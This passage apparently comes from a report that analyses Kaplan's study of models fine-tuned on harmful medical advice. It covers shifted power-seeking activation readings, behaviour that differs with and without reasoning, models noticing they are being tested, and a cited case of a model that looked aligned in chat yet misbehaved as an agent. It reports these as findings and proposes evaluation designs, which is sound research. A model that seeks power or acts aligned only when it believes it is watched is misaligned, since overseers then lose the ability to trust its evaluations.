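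Kaplan concludes that the model's disposition had changed and that reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers. Readings of the model's internal activity support this. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value under fully harmful training. However, training on correct advice alone had moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so the reading also responds to changes that aren't harmful.

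The reasoning did not seem to conceal bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that training on examples without reasoning may mainly have changed how the model answers when it does not reason. If so, the model has different tendencies with and without reasoning, and an evaluator who asks whether its values changed has to specify which setting they mean.

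The settings premise also needed care because readings of the unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and most of the comparisons with reasoning on involved different servers. A difference of that size is larger than every reasoning-on change in the table up to a harmful share of 75%, but far smaller than the 30-point drop with reasoning off.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two language models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, and gave them about 6 out of 7. On 11% to 15% of questions, Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning, both before and after the medical training. This rose to 75% when Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt instead of training Qwen on them, yet Qwen's answers about self-interest did not drift. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or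 less than the others.

This is some evidence that test recognition did not produce Kaplan's results. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Kaplan did not study models that hide a change deliberately. Kaplan also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

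The sixth premise therefore needs evidence from more than one setting. In the honesty evaluation, the organiser could run both versions with reasoning on and off, add prompts from real use, and include tasks where the model takes actions as well as writing replies. To separate honesty from ability, some prompts should cover facts that both versions can demonstrably recall. If version 2 misstates those facts more often in every setting, a change in values is a much better explanation than a change in knowledge or in the test conditions.
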